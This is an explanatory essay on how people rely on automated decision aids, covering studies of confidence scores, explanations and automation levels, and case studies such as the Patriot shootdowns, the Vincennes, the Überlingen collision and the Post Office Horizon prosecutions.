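A calibrated score can be useless for deciding when to follow the machine. A classifier that is right on 80% of films and displays "80%" on every one is perfectly calibrated, but the score doesn't tell the radiologist which films it has misread. To help the radiologist distinguish correct readings from errors, the score has to be lower when the machine is wrong.

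In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) asked 150 people how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity given a forecast of rain. They asked another 175 how likely they would be to approve a loan given the applicant's details and a predicted chance of repayment. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the outcome after each one.

Calibrating the model cut its error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. But people's decisions followed the calibrated scores about as closely as the uncalibrated ones.

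Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the scores using prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people decide under risk. According to the theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. If p is the displayed probability, its weight in the decision is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.71, a value fitted to US survey answers, people treat 90% as about 79% and 10% as about 17%. To compensate, the researchers made the displayed scores more extreme. If the true chance of rain is 79%, for example, the display should show about 90%.

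In both tasks, people's decisions followed these adjusted scores significantly more closely than the calibrated ones, but they reported no more trust in the model. This is further evidence that how much people say they trust a model is a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

People can agree more closely with the model without judging better. In the rain task they had no other information, but the loan officers had the applicant's details and may have given them too little weight. Stretching also spreads out the scores, which can by itself strengthen the correlation the researchers measured. The adjusted scores are no longer calibrated, so predictions shown as "90%" come true only 79% of the time.

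Other experiments that Nizri and colleagues review give mixed results. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but were not enough to improve joint decisions. In 2022 Vodrahalli and colleagues found that overstating an AI's confidence could make people's final answers more accurate. Overstating confidence could help where people give good advice too little weight, but it would also make the AI's wrong answers more persuasive.

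### Confidence in an answer, a step or a word

A language model's answer contains many claims, and a single score can't show which of them are doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Each answer appeared with either no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. Participants could also follow links and search the web.

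The last two columns again apply the formulas for discrimination and response bias:

| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 1.0 | −0.7 |

Shading individual words significantly raised agreement with the model overall. The effect of an answer's correctness on agreement did not vary significantly between displays, so the differences in how well people told correct answers from wrong ones could be due to chance. Accuracy was 62% to 66% in every group, with no significant differences. Shading a few doubtful words may make the rest of an answer look more reliable than it is.

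People who saw a score for each reasoning step searched the web less than those who saw no uncertainty information, and fewer of them clicked a link on a given question (an estimated 32%, compared with 56%). They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores let people judge reliability without outside sources. But people's answers were no more accurate, so the scores may just have given them something to study instead of the sources.

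The scores were a weak point because the researchers deliberately used common methods without selecting for quality, and language models often report high confidence in wrong answers. A score that reliably fell when the model was wrong might have helped more. The researchers also needed a different method and visual design for each level of detail, so the results can't show that detail alone caused the differences.

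### Why the pooled results favour explanations

The 2026 meta-analysis associated explanations with larger gains over people working alone, which persuasion could produce without any improvement in discrimination. Suppose an explanation raises the share of right advice that a person follows from 34% to 60%, and the share of wrong advice from 20% to 43%. Their d′ stays at 0.43, but they accept much more of everything. With independent errors, the formula for advised decisions gives:

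| Accuracy alone | With a bare verdict | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Person 70%, AI 80% | 75.4% | 78.4% |
| Person 80%, AI 70% | 80.0% | 78.1% |

The same explanation helps the weaker person and harms the stronger one. In the top row, it raises the pair's gain over the person alone from 5.4 points to 8.4, though the pair still does worse than the AI. The AI was usually the stronger partner in the decision tasks in the meta-analysis, so persuasive explanations would tend to look helpful there.

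The meta-analysis also compared different experiments, and those with explanations may have had better AI or easier tasks. Jain and colleagues and the innovation-challenge researchers compared displays on the same task with the same AI, so their results are better evidence about the displays themselves. Neither approach shows that explanations in general are good or bad, because "explanation" covers both a quotation that someone can check in seconds and an argument that they can only find convincing or unconvincing. An independent tie-breaker usually did better than people who received explained advice, so explanations do not remove the need for a good judge. Feedback may matter as much as the explanation's form, because in Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, explanations were associated with better results only when people also learned which answers were correct.

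## What goes wrong when the person sees only what the machine has already processed?

Quotations helped the raters in Jain and colleagues' experiment because the raters could read them and draw their own conclusions. Many machines give people only a conclusion. A radar operator sees the word "target" beside a moving dot, and a benefits officer sees "high risk" beside a name. Both can accept or reject the label, but without the radar signals or records behind it, they can't find out where it went wrong.

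### Four stages a machine can take over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered designers a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. They divided the work into four stages:

- *Gathering.* The machine collects and filters information, for example by drawing a nurse's attention to an abnormal reading.
- *Analysis.* It combines the information into an assessment, such as a diagnosis.
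- *Choice.* It recommends or selects an action, such as a treatment.
- *Action.* It carries the action out, as an automatic infusion pump does.

A machine can take over more of one stage of a decision than of another. For example, a doctor can choose a treatment unaided after an automated diagnosis, or diagnose unaided and let a program select the treatment. At the choice stage, the machine might only list some options, it might pick one and act on it unless the person objects, or it might decide alone.

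A person who controls only the decision and the action still depends on how the machine gathered and interpreted the information. If a machine has decided which radar signals to display and what each one is, the officer who decides whether to fire can add only what they know from other sources. In 2003, a Patriot missile crew shot down a British aircraft that the Patriot system had classified as a missile.

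In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. They counted a design as more automated if it took over later stages or more of a given stage. For each experiment, they ranked the designs by automation and by results, then measured how well the two rankings matched using Kendall's tau. Without ties, this is

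τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is +1 if the more automated design always did better and −1 if it always did worse.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better results while it worked and worse results when it failed and people suddenly had to take over. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the farther it falls. The correlations between automation and performance were stronger in the six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice, at +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation,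 and they recommend leaving people some part in the choice wherever taking over after a failure is a serious concern.

The −0.90 seems to come from only two of those six experiments, both run by members of the same team. The rankings also show the direction of an effect but not its size, and most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a critic that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex workplaces, and that researchers should move away from artificial situations.

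In these experiments, a breakdown also meant that the automation stopped and the person knew they had to take over. A machine that keeps producing confident wrong answers gives no such signal. Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, showed no change in four and rose in two.

### How a label destroys information

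Automated analysis can cause problems even when a person makes the decision, because a label hides differences between cases. Suppose a radar system displays "target" whenever it estimates the probability of a real target at above 50%. In half of these alerts its estimate is 55%, and in the other half it is 95%. The operator sees the same word in both cases, and over many alerts it is right 75% of the time.

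The operator can also call the aircraft by radio. Suppose 80% of harmless aircraft answer and only 20% of real targets do, so an answer is evidence of 4 to 1 against a target. If the radio evidence is independent of the radar evidence, the operator should divide the odds by 4:

| What the operator sees | Odds before the radio call | Odds after an answer | Probability of a target |
|---|---|---|---|
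| 55% | 1.22 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 95% | 19 | 4.75 | 83% |
| "Target" | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |

An operator who sees only the label arrives at an estimate of 43% and overrules the alert, which is right for weak alerts but wrong for strong ones. The operator has reasoned correctly, because 43% is the correct average across all the alerts that get an answer, but that average isn't the right figure for any individual alert.

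Over 1,000 alerts, 750 of them real, the operator's options compare as follows:

| Rule | Real targets dismissed | Harmless aircraft reported as targets | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every alert | 0 | 250 | 750 |
| Use the label and the radio | 150 | 50 | 800 |
| Use the probability and the radio | 55 | 70 | 875 |

The radio could have added 125 correct reports to the system's own 750. With only the label to go on, the operator adds 50. (This treats both errors as equally serious. An officer deciding whether to fire should demand far more than a probability of 50%.)

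Weaker contrary evidence leads to the opposite mistake. If the operator's evidence is only 2 to 1 against a target, the probability based on the label is still 60%, so the operator accepts every alert. For the 55% alerts, the correct probability is 38%, and the operator should reject them. The same label therefore causes underreliance when the operator's contrary evidence is fairly strong and overreliance when it is fairly weak. Training the operator to trust the system more, or less, would reduce one error and increase the other.

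Displaying the probability would fix this problem if the operator could use it well. But the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw exact probabilities and were no more accurate on average. One reason is that a probability doesn't show whether it already reflects the evidence the person is about to add, or whether one of the machine's inputs was wrong. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County could look for input errors because they had access to a family's records as well as the score.

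### The user as the machine's assistant

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods described how engineers came to build expert systems whose answers people could only accept or reject. These programs apply rules taken from human specialists. Their designers focused on getting the program to usually reach the right answer, and left the user to type in whatever data the program requested and to catch any bad answers. Woods wrote that designers were, in effect, using the person as an interface between the machine and its environment.

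When users rejected the system's answers, designers tended to see a problem with user acceptance rather than a fault in the system. Woods cites a 1983 suggestion that a medical program should let doctors enter the facts they considered important even if the program did not use them.

Woods thought this arrangement put the user in a double bind. Users are responsible for the outcome but have little authority, since they can only accept or reject the machine's output. If the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them, they may never override the machine. Or they may reject all of its output and look for grounds to call the machine unreliable. A doctor who refers a patient to a human specialist avoids this, because authority and responsibility usually pass to the specialist together.

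A user who rejects the machine's answer also has nothing to build on. Woods quotes a description of a computer chip layout program that leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer has to connect them but doesn't know why the program put the parts where it did, so they have to think through the whole layout from the beginning.

Woods's expert system was hypothetical, but he soon helped to study a real one. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, watched technicians diagnose faults in electromechanical equipment with an expert system that asked the questions. The designers had expected the technicians just to gather data. But the technicians also had to deal with conditions the system couldn't handle, work from instructions that left out information they needed, and recover from errors. This took knowledge of the equipment and active thought, which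 the designers had assumed they would not need.

### Pilots and a poor computer plan

People can also go wrong when they have the raw data, if they see the machine's answer first. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots replan flights using different versions of a planning aid. Some versions helped pilots work out a new route themselves, and another also proposed one.

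The design strongly influenced how the pilots thought about the problem and how well they did. All of them could look at the weather and the map, but when the computer's plan was poor, pilots who had been shown it were more likely to choose it than pilots who had been left to explore the options.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) point out in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* that designers cannot foresee every situation, so a planning aid will sometimes fail. Designers usually keep a person in the loop as a "safety valve", someone who can apply their own expertise when that happens. But if the aid has already shaped the person's view of the situation, the person is less likely to notice the failure. Access to the evidence therefore isn't always enough, and the person may also need to look at it before the machine suggests what it means.

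### Physicians who could not learn from results

A person who sees only labels might still discover from experience that the labels are wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 people who said they worked as doctors. The participants saw 60 imaginary patients each, all with an invented disease, and decided whether to give them a drug that was still under development. They knew only whether an AI had labelled the patient as having high or low sensitivity to the drug. After each decision, they immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

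The patients' labels made no difference to their recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other doctors, 70% recovered with or without it. The doctors then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

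| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels when choosing whom to treat, and at the end they still believed that the drug worked better for the "high sensitivity" group. In the second experiment, they also believed that an ineffective drug worked.

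The doctors' own choices helped hide the AI's mistake. At the average rates in the first experiment, a doctor would give the drug to about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others. About 19 of the "high sensitivity" patients and 14 of the others would recover. This difference comes entirely from how often the doctor used the drug, but it looks like proof that the AI was right. Only three "high sensitivity" patients would go untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug.

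In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, people tended to do better with an AI when they learned the correct answers. These doctors learned how each patient fared, but the labels influenced which outcomes they saw. To test a label, a doctor has to ignore it for some patients. In a real clinic, that could mean withholding a drug from people expected to benefit from it.

Some of the doctors' persistence was more reasonable than it looks. In the first experiment, one group had 27 treated patients and the other had 17, so the difference between their recovery rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The results are compatible with a true difference of almost 30 points in either direction. Even with perfect memory of every result, a doctor who initially believed the AI would have had no strong reason to drop the idea of a moderate difference between the groups.

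The doctors had less excuse for believing in a useless drug. A typical doctor in the second experiment treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, enough to estimate the drug's effect with a standard error of about 12 points. The average rating, about 57, was nearly five standard errors above zero.

Part of that error may come from the question the doctors were asked. In both experiments, their ratings for the "high sensitivity" group were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some doctors may have reported that percentage instead of comparing it with what happened to untreated patients. That would explain why the ratings were high, but not why they differed by about 20 points between two groups that recovered equally often.

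Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The doctors had no knowledge of the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI was validated, and medical training encourages them to follow established protocols. The experiments also had no comparison group that worked without labels or received them from a human expert. They therefore show that a wrong label can mislead doctors, but not that a wrong label from an AI misleads them more than one from another source. In *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (2025), members of the public had made the same mistakes with patient classifications that weren't presented as the work of an AI.

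In the first experiment, the doctors' general attitudes to AI and their views of this AI's reliability had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

Doctors can do better when they know something about the case. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a diagnostic study in which physicians' accuracy held steady even when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students, who had clinical knowledge but much less practice, deferred to the wrong advice more. The physicians could compare the AI's reasoning with what they had learned from real patients. Vinas and colleagues deliberately prevented this comparison in their own study by inventing the disease and withholding each patient's history.

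### Criticising the person's answer

Woods saw an alternative in programs that criticise the user's plan instead of proposing one. The person gathers the evidence and forms a view, and the machine warns of a missing precondition, an overlooked fact or a side effect. He drew on studies of people seeking help from computer specialists. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the specialist asked for particular facts, thought for a while and announced a solution, often to a narrower problem than the one the person had. In the better meetings, the specialist and the person both helped define the problem.

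In 1999 Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues tested a program of this kind with laboratory technologists, who use a grid of test reactions to identify the antibodies in a patient's blood. The technologists ruled antibodies in or out on the screen, and the program alerted them when a step looked mistaken. Those who received criticism made far fewer wrong identifications than those who used the same screens without it. The second group got no advice, so this comparison does not show that criticism works better than a proposed answer.

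The "safety net" in the German breast-screening study worked similarly. It alerted radiologists only after they had judged a mammogram to be normal, so they could compare the alert with what they had already seen.

A critic has the weaknesses of any alarm, and it can catch only the mistakes its designers built it to detect. But it leaves the person with a complete line of reasoning of their own, which the engineer with five unconnected wires did not have.

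### Checking an AI's conclusion against the data

Language models have made it easy to work from a summary without opening the source. A summary, like a label, loses information, and a reader who has only the summary can't tell what is missing. One remedy is to show the source beside the summary.

In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a browser extension they built for fact-checking articles based on statistics. Beside the article, a reader can have an AI check a claim automatically, question an AI in a chat, search the underlying dataset as a table, or draw charts from it. The reader then writes the verdict.

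Twenty-two people used the extension on one article. Some began with the AI's check and confirmed it by hand, some examined the data first and used the AI as a supplement, and others worked with both side by side. They checked the AI's conclusions mainly with charts. They trusted the AI more when several tools gave the same answer and less when its answers were inconsistent.

Whether agreement between AI tools should increase trust depends on what the tools share. If two tools misread a column heading in the same way, their agreement is not extra evidence. A chart the reader builds is a better check because the reader chooses which rows and columns to compare, but it can't reveal an error in the dataset itself.

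The study shows that at least some readers will examine the data behind an AI's conclusion when the two are presented together. It was exploratory and had no group that saw only the AI's conclusions, so it doesn't show how much access to the data improved people's verdicts. It also depended on someone having published the data.

### Nobody can recheck everything

Woods concluded from these problems that engineers should design and test the person and the machine as a single system, which he called a *joint cognitive system*, and judge it by whether the two together do better than either could alone. Vaccaro and colleagues later called this standard synergy. A more accurate program doesn't necessarily make a better system, because the improvement may make the person less able to notice the program's remaining errors. Woods also wanted people to treat a machine's output as evidence or testimony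 rather than as a solution to accept or reject.

People use machines because they can't examine everything themselves. A radar operator cannot inspect the raw signals from every aircraft, and a radiologist who had to retrace a classifier's calculations could not finish a day's films. Bainbridge made the same point about process plants.

However, people can get most of the benefit without reopening every case. In the radar example, 650 of the 1,000 aircraft don't answer the radio. For these, the operator's own evidence supports the label, so learning whether the system's estimate was 55% or 95% would not change the report. The operator could open only the alerts for the 350 aircraft that answer and still get all 75 of the extra correct reports that the probabilities can provide.

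This method misses errors that the person and the machine share. Fifty of the 650 silent aircraft are harmless, and nothing prompts the operator to look at them again. An organisation can look for these errors by examining a random sample of cases in full, whether or not the person and the machine disagreed. If the machine is wrong in one case in 20, a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of its errors. Someone still has to recognise the error. The audit comes too late for the people in the sampled cases, but it can reveal a fault that would otherwise affect thousands more.

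Reopening a case is worthwhile only if the person can add something. Woods wrote when expert systems were at best usually right, and he assumed that the person and the machine each had part of the necessary expertise. If the machine is much stronger, a person with no information of their own may replace more right answers than wrong ones. Even then, somebody has to be able to find out why a particular answer was wrong. A loan officer who remembers that an applicant repaid an earlier debt needs to see whether the program's inputs included that repayment. The officer can check this only if the designers made the program keep its inputs and intermediate results in a form that people can inspect.

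## What happened in real cases where a machine could not be challenged, or was wrongly overruled?

Official inquiries have examined four cases: a Patriot missile battery in Kuwait in 2003, the British sub-postmasters accused of theft on the evidence of an accounting system, the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, and a mid-air collision over southern Germany in 2002. In the first two, the machine was wrong and hard to challenge. The Patriot crew had about a minute to check the system's answer, and the sub-postmasters had years but could not see the data behind the accusation. In the other two, the machine was largely right, but people misread it or obeyed someone else.

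### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The software's criteria for identifying these missiles were broad enough to cover many types from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the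 criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The battery also sent the aircraft a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not try the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. Patriot already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying an object as a missile, so the missing reply was not independent evidence, though it may have looked like confirmation.

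The crew had little other information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the crew followed the rules for self-defence, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had taught them little about recognising false alarms.

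Those rules suited a war with many enemy missiles and few friendly aircraft. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted only nine engagements of enemy missiles during some 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot shot down aircraft on just two of those flights, about one in 20,000, yet the Army psychologist John Hawley counted these as two of its 11 engagements. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very rare misclassification can account for a large share of the shots, just as false alarms outnumber real cancers in screening. All nine enemy missiles were ballistic, so the only target that the board describes Patriot firing at as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, a friendly aircraft.

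After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could check again before anything fired. The launchers were under this arrangement when a second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, was shot down on 2 April. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the launch to radar interference, which produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order set off a launch. With no ballistic missile there, the missile's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

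US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Central Command said that two batteries each mistook the jet for a missile, that their matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real, and that the command centre then ordered the launch. The accounts disagree about whether the officer meant to fire. If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because the officer did not know, or had forgotten, what mode the machines were in. If Central Command is right, people treated two readings from similar machines as independent evidence.

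Investigators found training faults that went well beyond these two crews. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of the airspace had atrophied. Bainbridge had predicted this kind of skill loss among process plant operators. Hawley adds that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army grew complacent about Patriot, cut training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills" rather than critical thinking.

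Better-trained crews would still have had trouble with the design. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to defend against a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space, where there are few friendly aircraft to hit. Hawley says the mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping it. He had warned the Army about using it in Patriot in an unpublished 1992 paper. A specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in Iraq.

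The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. The Army began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, and the Air Force took over the authority to fire. The transfer of authority is a problem when a ballistic missile is incoming, because it often arrives too soon for a battery to ask permission. Hawley, who is skeptical of automation, still thinks a mass missile attack would overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling each shot.

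### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airfield. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner's position, altitude and speed, but did not identify the type of aircraft. The crew decided that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them, and about seven minutes after take-off the captain, Will Rogers, had it shot down, killing all 290 people aboard.

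The Navy's investigators compared the Vincennes crew's reports with the data that Aegis had recorded. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that the airliner had been climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor and that the crew had misinterpreted the data on its altitude, speed and bearing. The crew thought they were reporting what Aegis showed, and nobody on board decided to overrule it. The investigators suspected that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data had played a large part, since a crew that expects an attack may read ambiguous figures as signs of an attack.

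The crew had the altitude data, but it was hard to use, especially when they were already in a gun battle. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it from a small display and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

The computer may also have contributed to the mistake. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the *Vincennes* and USS *Sides* had each given the airliner a track number. Aegis merged the two tracks under the *Sides*'s number and reassigned the *Vincennes*'s number, 4474, to a US Navy jet elsewhere. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots. The measurements were all correct, but these described the Navy jet, and Rogers didn't know the number had been reassigned. The official finding that the crew misread good data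 therefore doesn't fully explain the mistake.

The disaster also had human causes. David Carlson, the captain of the *Sides*, was watching the same aircraft on his own ship's radar. He saw it climb steadily and detected none of the electronic emissions he would expect from an F-14, so he judged it to be an airliner. He didn't pass this on because he assumed that the more advanced Aegis system gave the *Vincennes* a better picture than his own. As a result, Rogers did not get a second opinion that was independent and correct.

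The crew also took the aircraft's silence as a sign that it was hostile. The *Vincennes* got no reply to its repeated radio warnings, but it sent most of them on a military distress frequency that airliners do not monitor. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying the captain "never received the clear evidence" he thought he needed that the aircraft was not joining the fight. The ship's own computer held that evidence. Crowe's statement implies that the aircraft was presumed hostile until proven otherwise.

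According to the covering memorandum of the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the defence secretary approved the findings, as modified by senior officers, and ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure. The useful changes were to show on the main screens whether an aircraft was climbing, and to make sure that each number referred to the same aircraft for everyone. If the navy had blamed only the machine, it might have bought a more accurate radar, which would have changed nothing.

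### The Überlingen collision

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich, working for the Swiss company Skyguide, was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works without help from the ground. The TCAS units on two converging aircraft exchange signals and choose opposite manoeuvres, so if one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend".

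The controller noticed the danger late. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. Ongoing maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning on his radar screen. It had also disabled the main telephone lines, so controllers in Germany who saw the planes converging could not reach him. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their TCAS instructed them to climb, and the Boeing's TCAS instructed its crew to descend.

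One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. Another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction, and they kept descending. The Boeing's crew also descended, following their own TCAS instruction. The planes collided just under 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev's crew could see the other plane's position on a display, but they had 36 seconds between the TCAS instruction and the collision, and they never told the controller that the instruction conflicted with his. The controller could not see the TCAS instructions. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but he did not take it in.

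German accident investigators reported in 2004 that the controller had acted too late to keep the aircraft a safe distance apart, and that the Tupolev's crew had kept descending against the TCAS instruction. They also criticised Skyguide for tolerating one-man night shifts. But they put much of the blame on the rules, which they found incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual called TCAS an additional aid and said that following the controller correctly was one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, so a crew that obeyed the controller could reasonably think they were following the rules.

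It might seem that any clear rule would have prevented the collision, whichever side it favoured. It wouldn't have, because the controller had spoken to only one of the crews:

| Rule | Tupolev | Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear, as it was | Obeys controller, descends | Obeys TCAS, descends | Collision |
| Controller always prevails | Obeys controller, descends | Hears nothing from controller, so obeys TCAS and descends | Collision |
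| TCAS always prevails | Obeys TCAS, climbs | Obeys TCAS, descends | They pass safely |

TCAS coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft, so if one crew overrules it, obeying it can become dangerous for the other. It also has more recent information than a controller, because it measures the distance to the other aircraft about once a second, while a controller's radar picture takes several seconds to refresh.

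In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Authorities had already had a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend and the other followed a TCAS instruction, also to descend.

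### The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

In 1999 the Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Sub-postmasters ran most of those branches as independent contractors. When Horizon calculated that a branch should have more cash than it did, the Post Office treated the shortfall as the sub-postmaster's debt. Many sub-postmasters were prosecuted for theft or false accounting, often by the Post Office itself.

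Sub-postmasters using Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could count their cash and print their branch's transactions, but they could not inspect the software, the list of its known faults or the fuller records kept by its supplier, Fujitsu. The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon gave them no way to dispute a shortfall on the system. They had to telephone a helpline to dispute it, and they had to accept the figure on the screen to keep trading. Later that year the court found that faults in Horizon had created false shortfalls on many occasions, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely.

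The public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report, on the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation, in July 2025. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, the Post Office wrongly prosecuted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, at least 59 people contemplated suicide, and there is a "real possibility" that 13 killed themselves because of what happened to them. Managers kept insisting that Horizon was accurate when they should have known it was faulty. The Post Office Horizon Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) notes that some people had to repay small sums while others went to prison.

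The inquiry has not yet published its findings on how the prosecutions happened. In July 2026, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the other five volumes were still some months away. He must first warn everyone he intends to criticise and consider their replies.

### The presumption that computers work

The courts made Horizon's figures harder to contest. Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales relying on a computer's record had to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, and the courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show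 otherwise.

If a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the burden of proof shifts back to the prosecution. But that evidence is usually inside the system, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, and the defendant is unlikely to have access to it. Sub-postmasters needed Fujitsu's records to cast doubt on Horizon, but while the court presumed that Horizon worked, they had difficulty explaining why they needed the records.

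The presumption also ignores that a computer can be right nearly all the time and still be wrong in many of the cases that reach court. Suppose accounting software creates a false shortfall in one monthly account in 10,000, and sub-postmasters steal from one in 10,000. The software is then right 99.99% of the time. But nobody prosecutes over accounts that balance, and among those with a shortfall, half the sub-postmasters are innocent. These numbers are invented, and real shortfalls also come from honest mistakes at the counter. Similarly, Patriot made errors on a tiny fraction of flights in Iraq, but those errors were a large fraction of its shots.

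Some presumption that machines work properly is practical, because without it prosecutors might have to prove that a phone works every time they rely on a text message. In its 2025 consultation, the government therefore proposed that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, such as accounts or the output of an AI system, and exclude evidence that a device merely records. It put breathalyser readings in the excluded group, which is odd because a breathalyser calculates the alcohol level from a sensor's signal and can get the calculation wrong. A better test might be whether the machine's output is a conclusion that someone could dispute.

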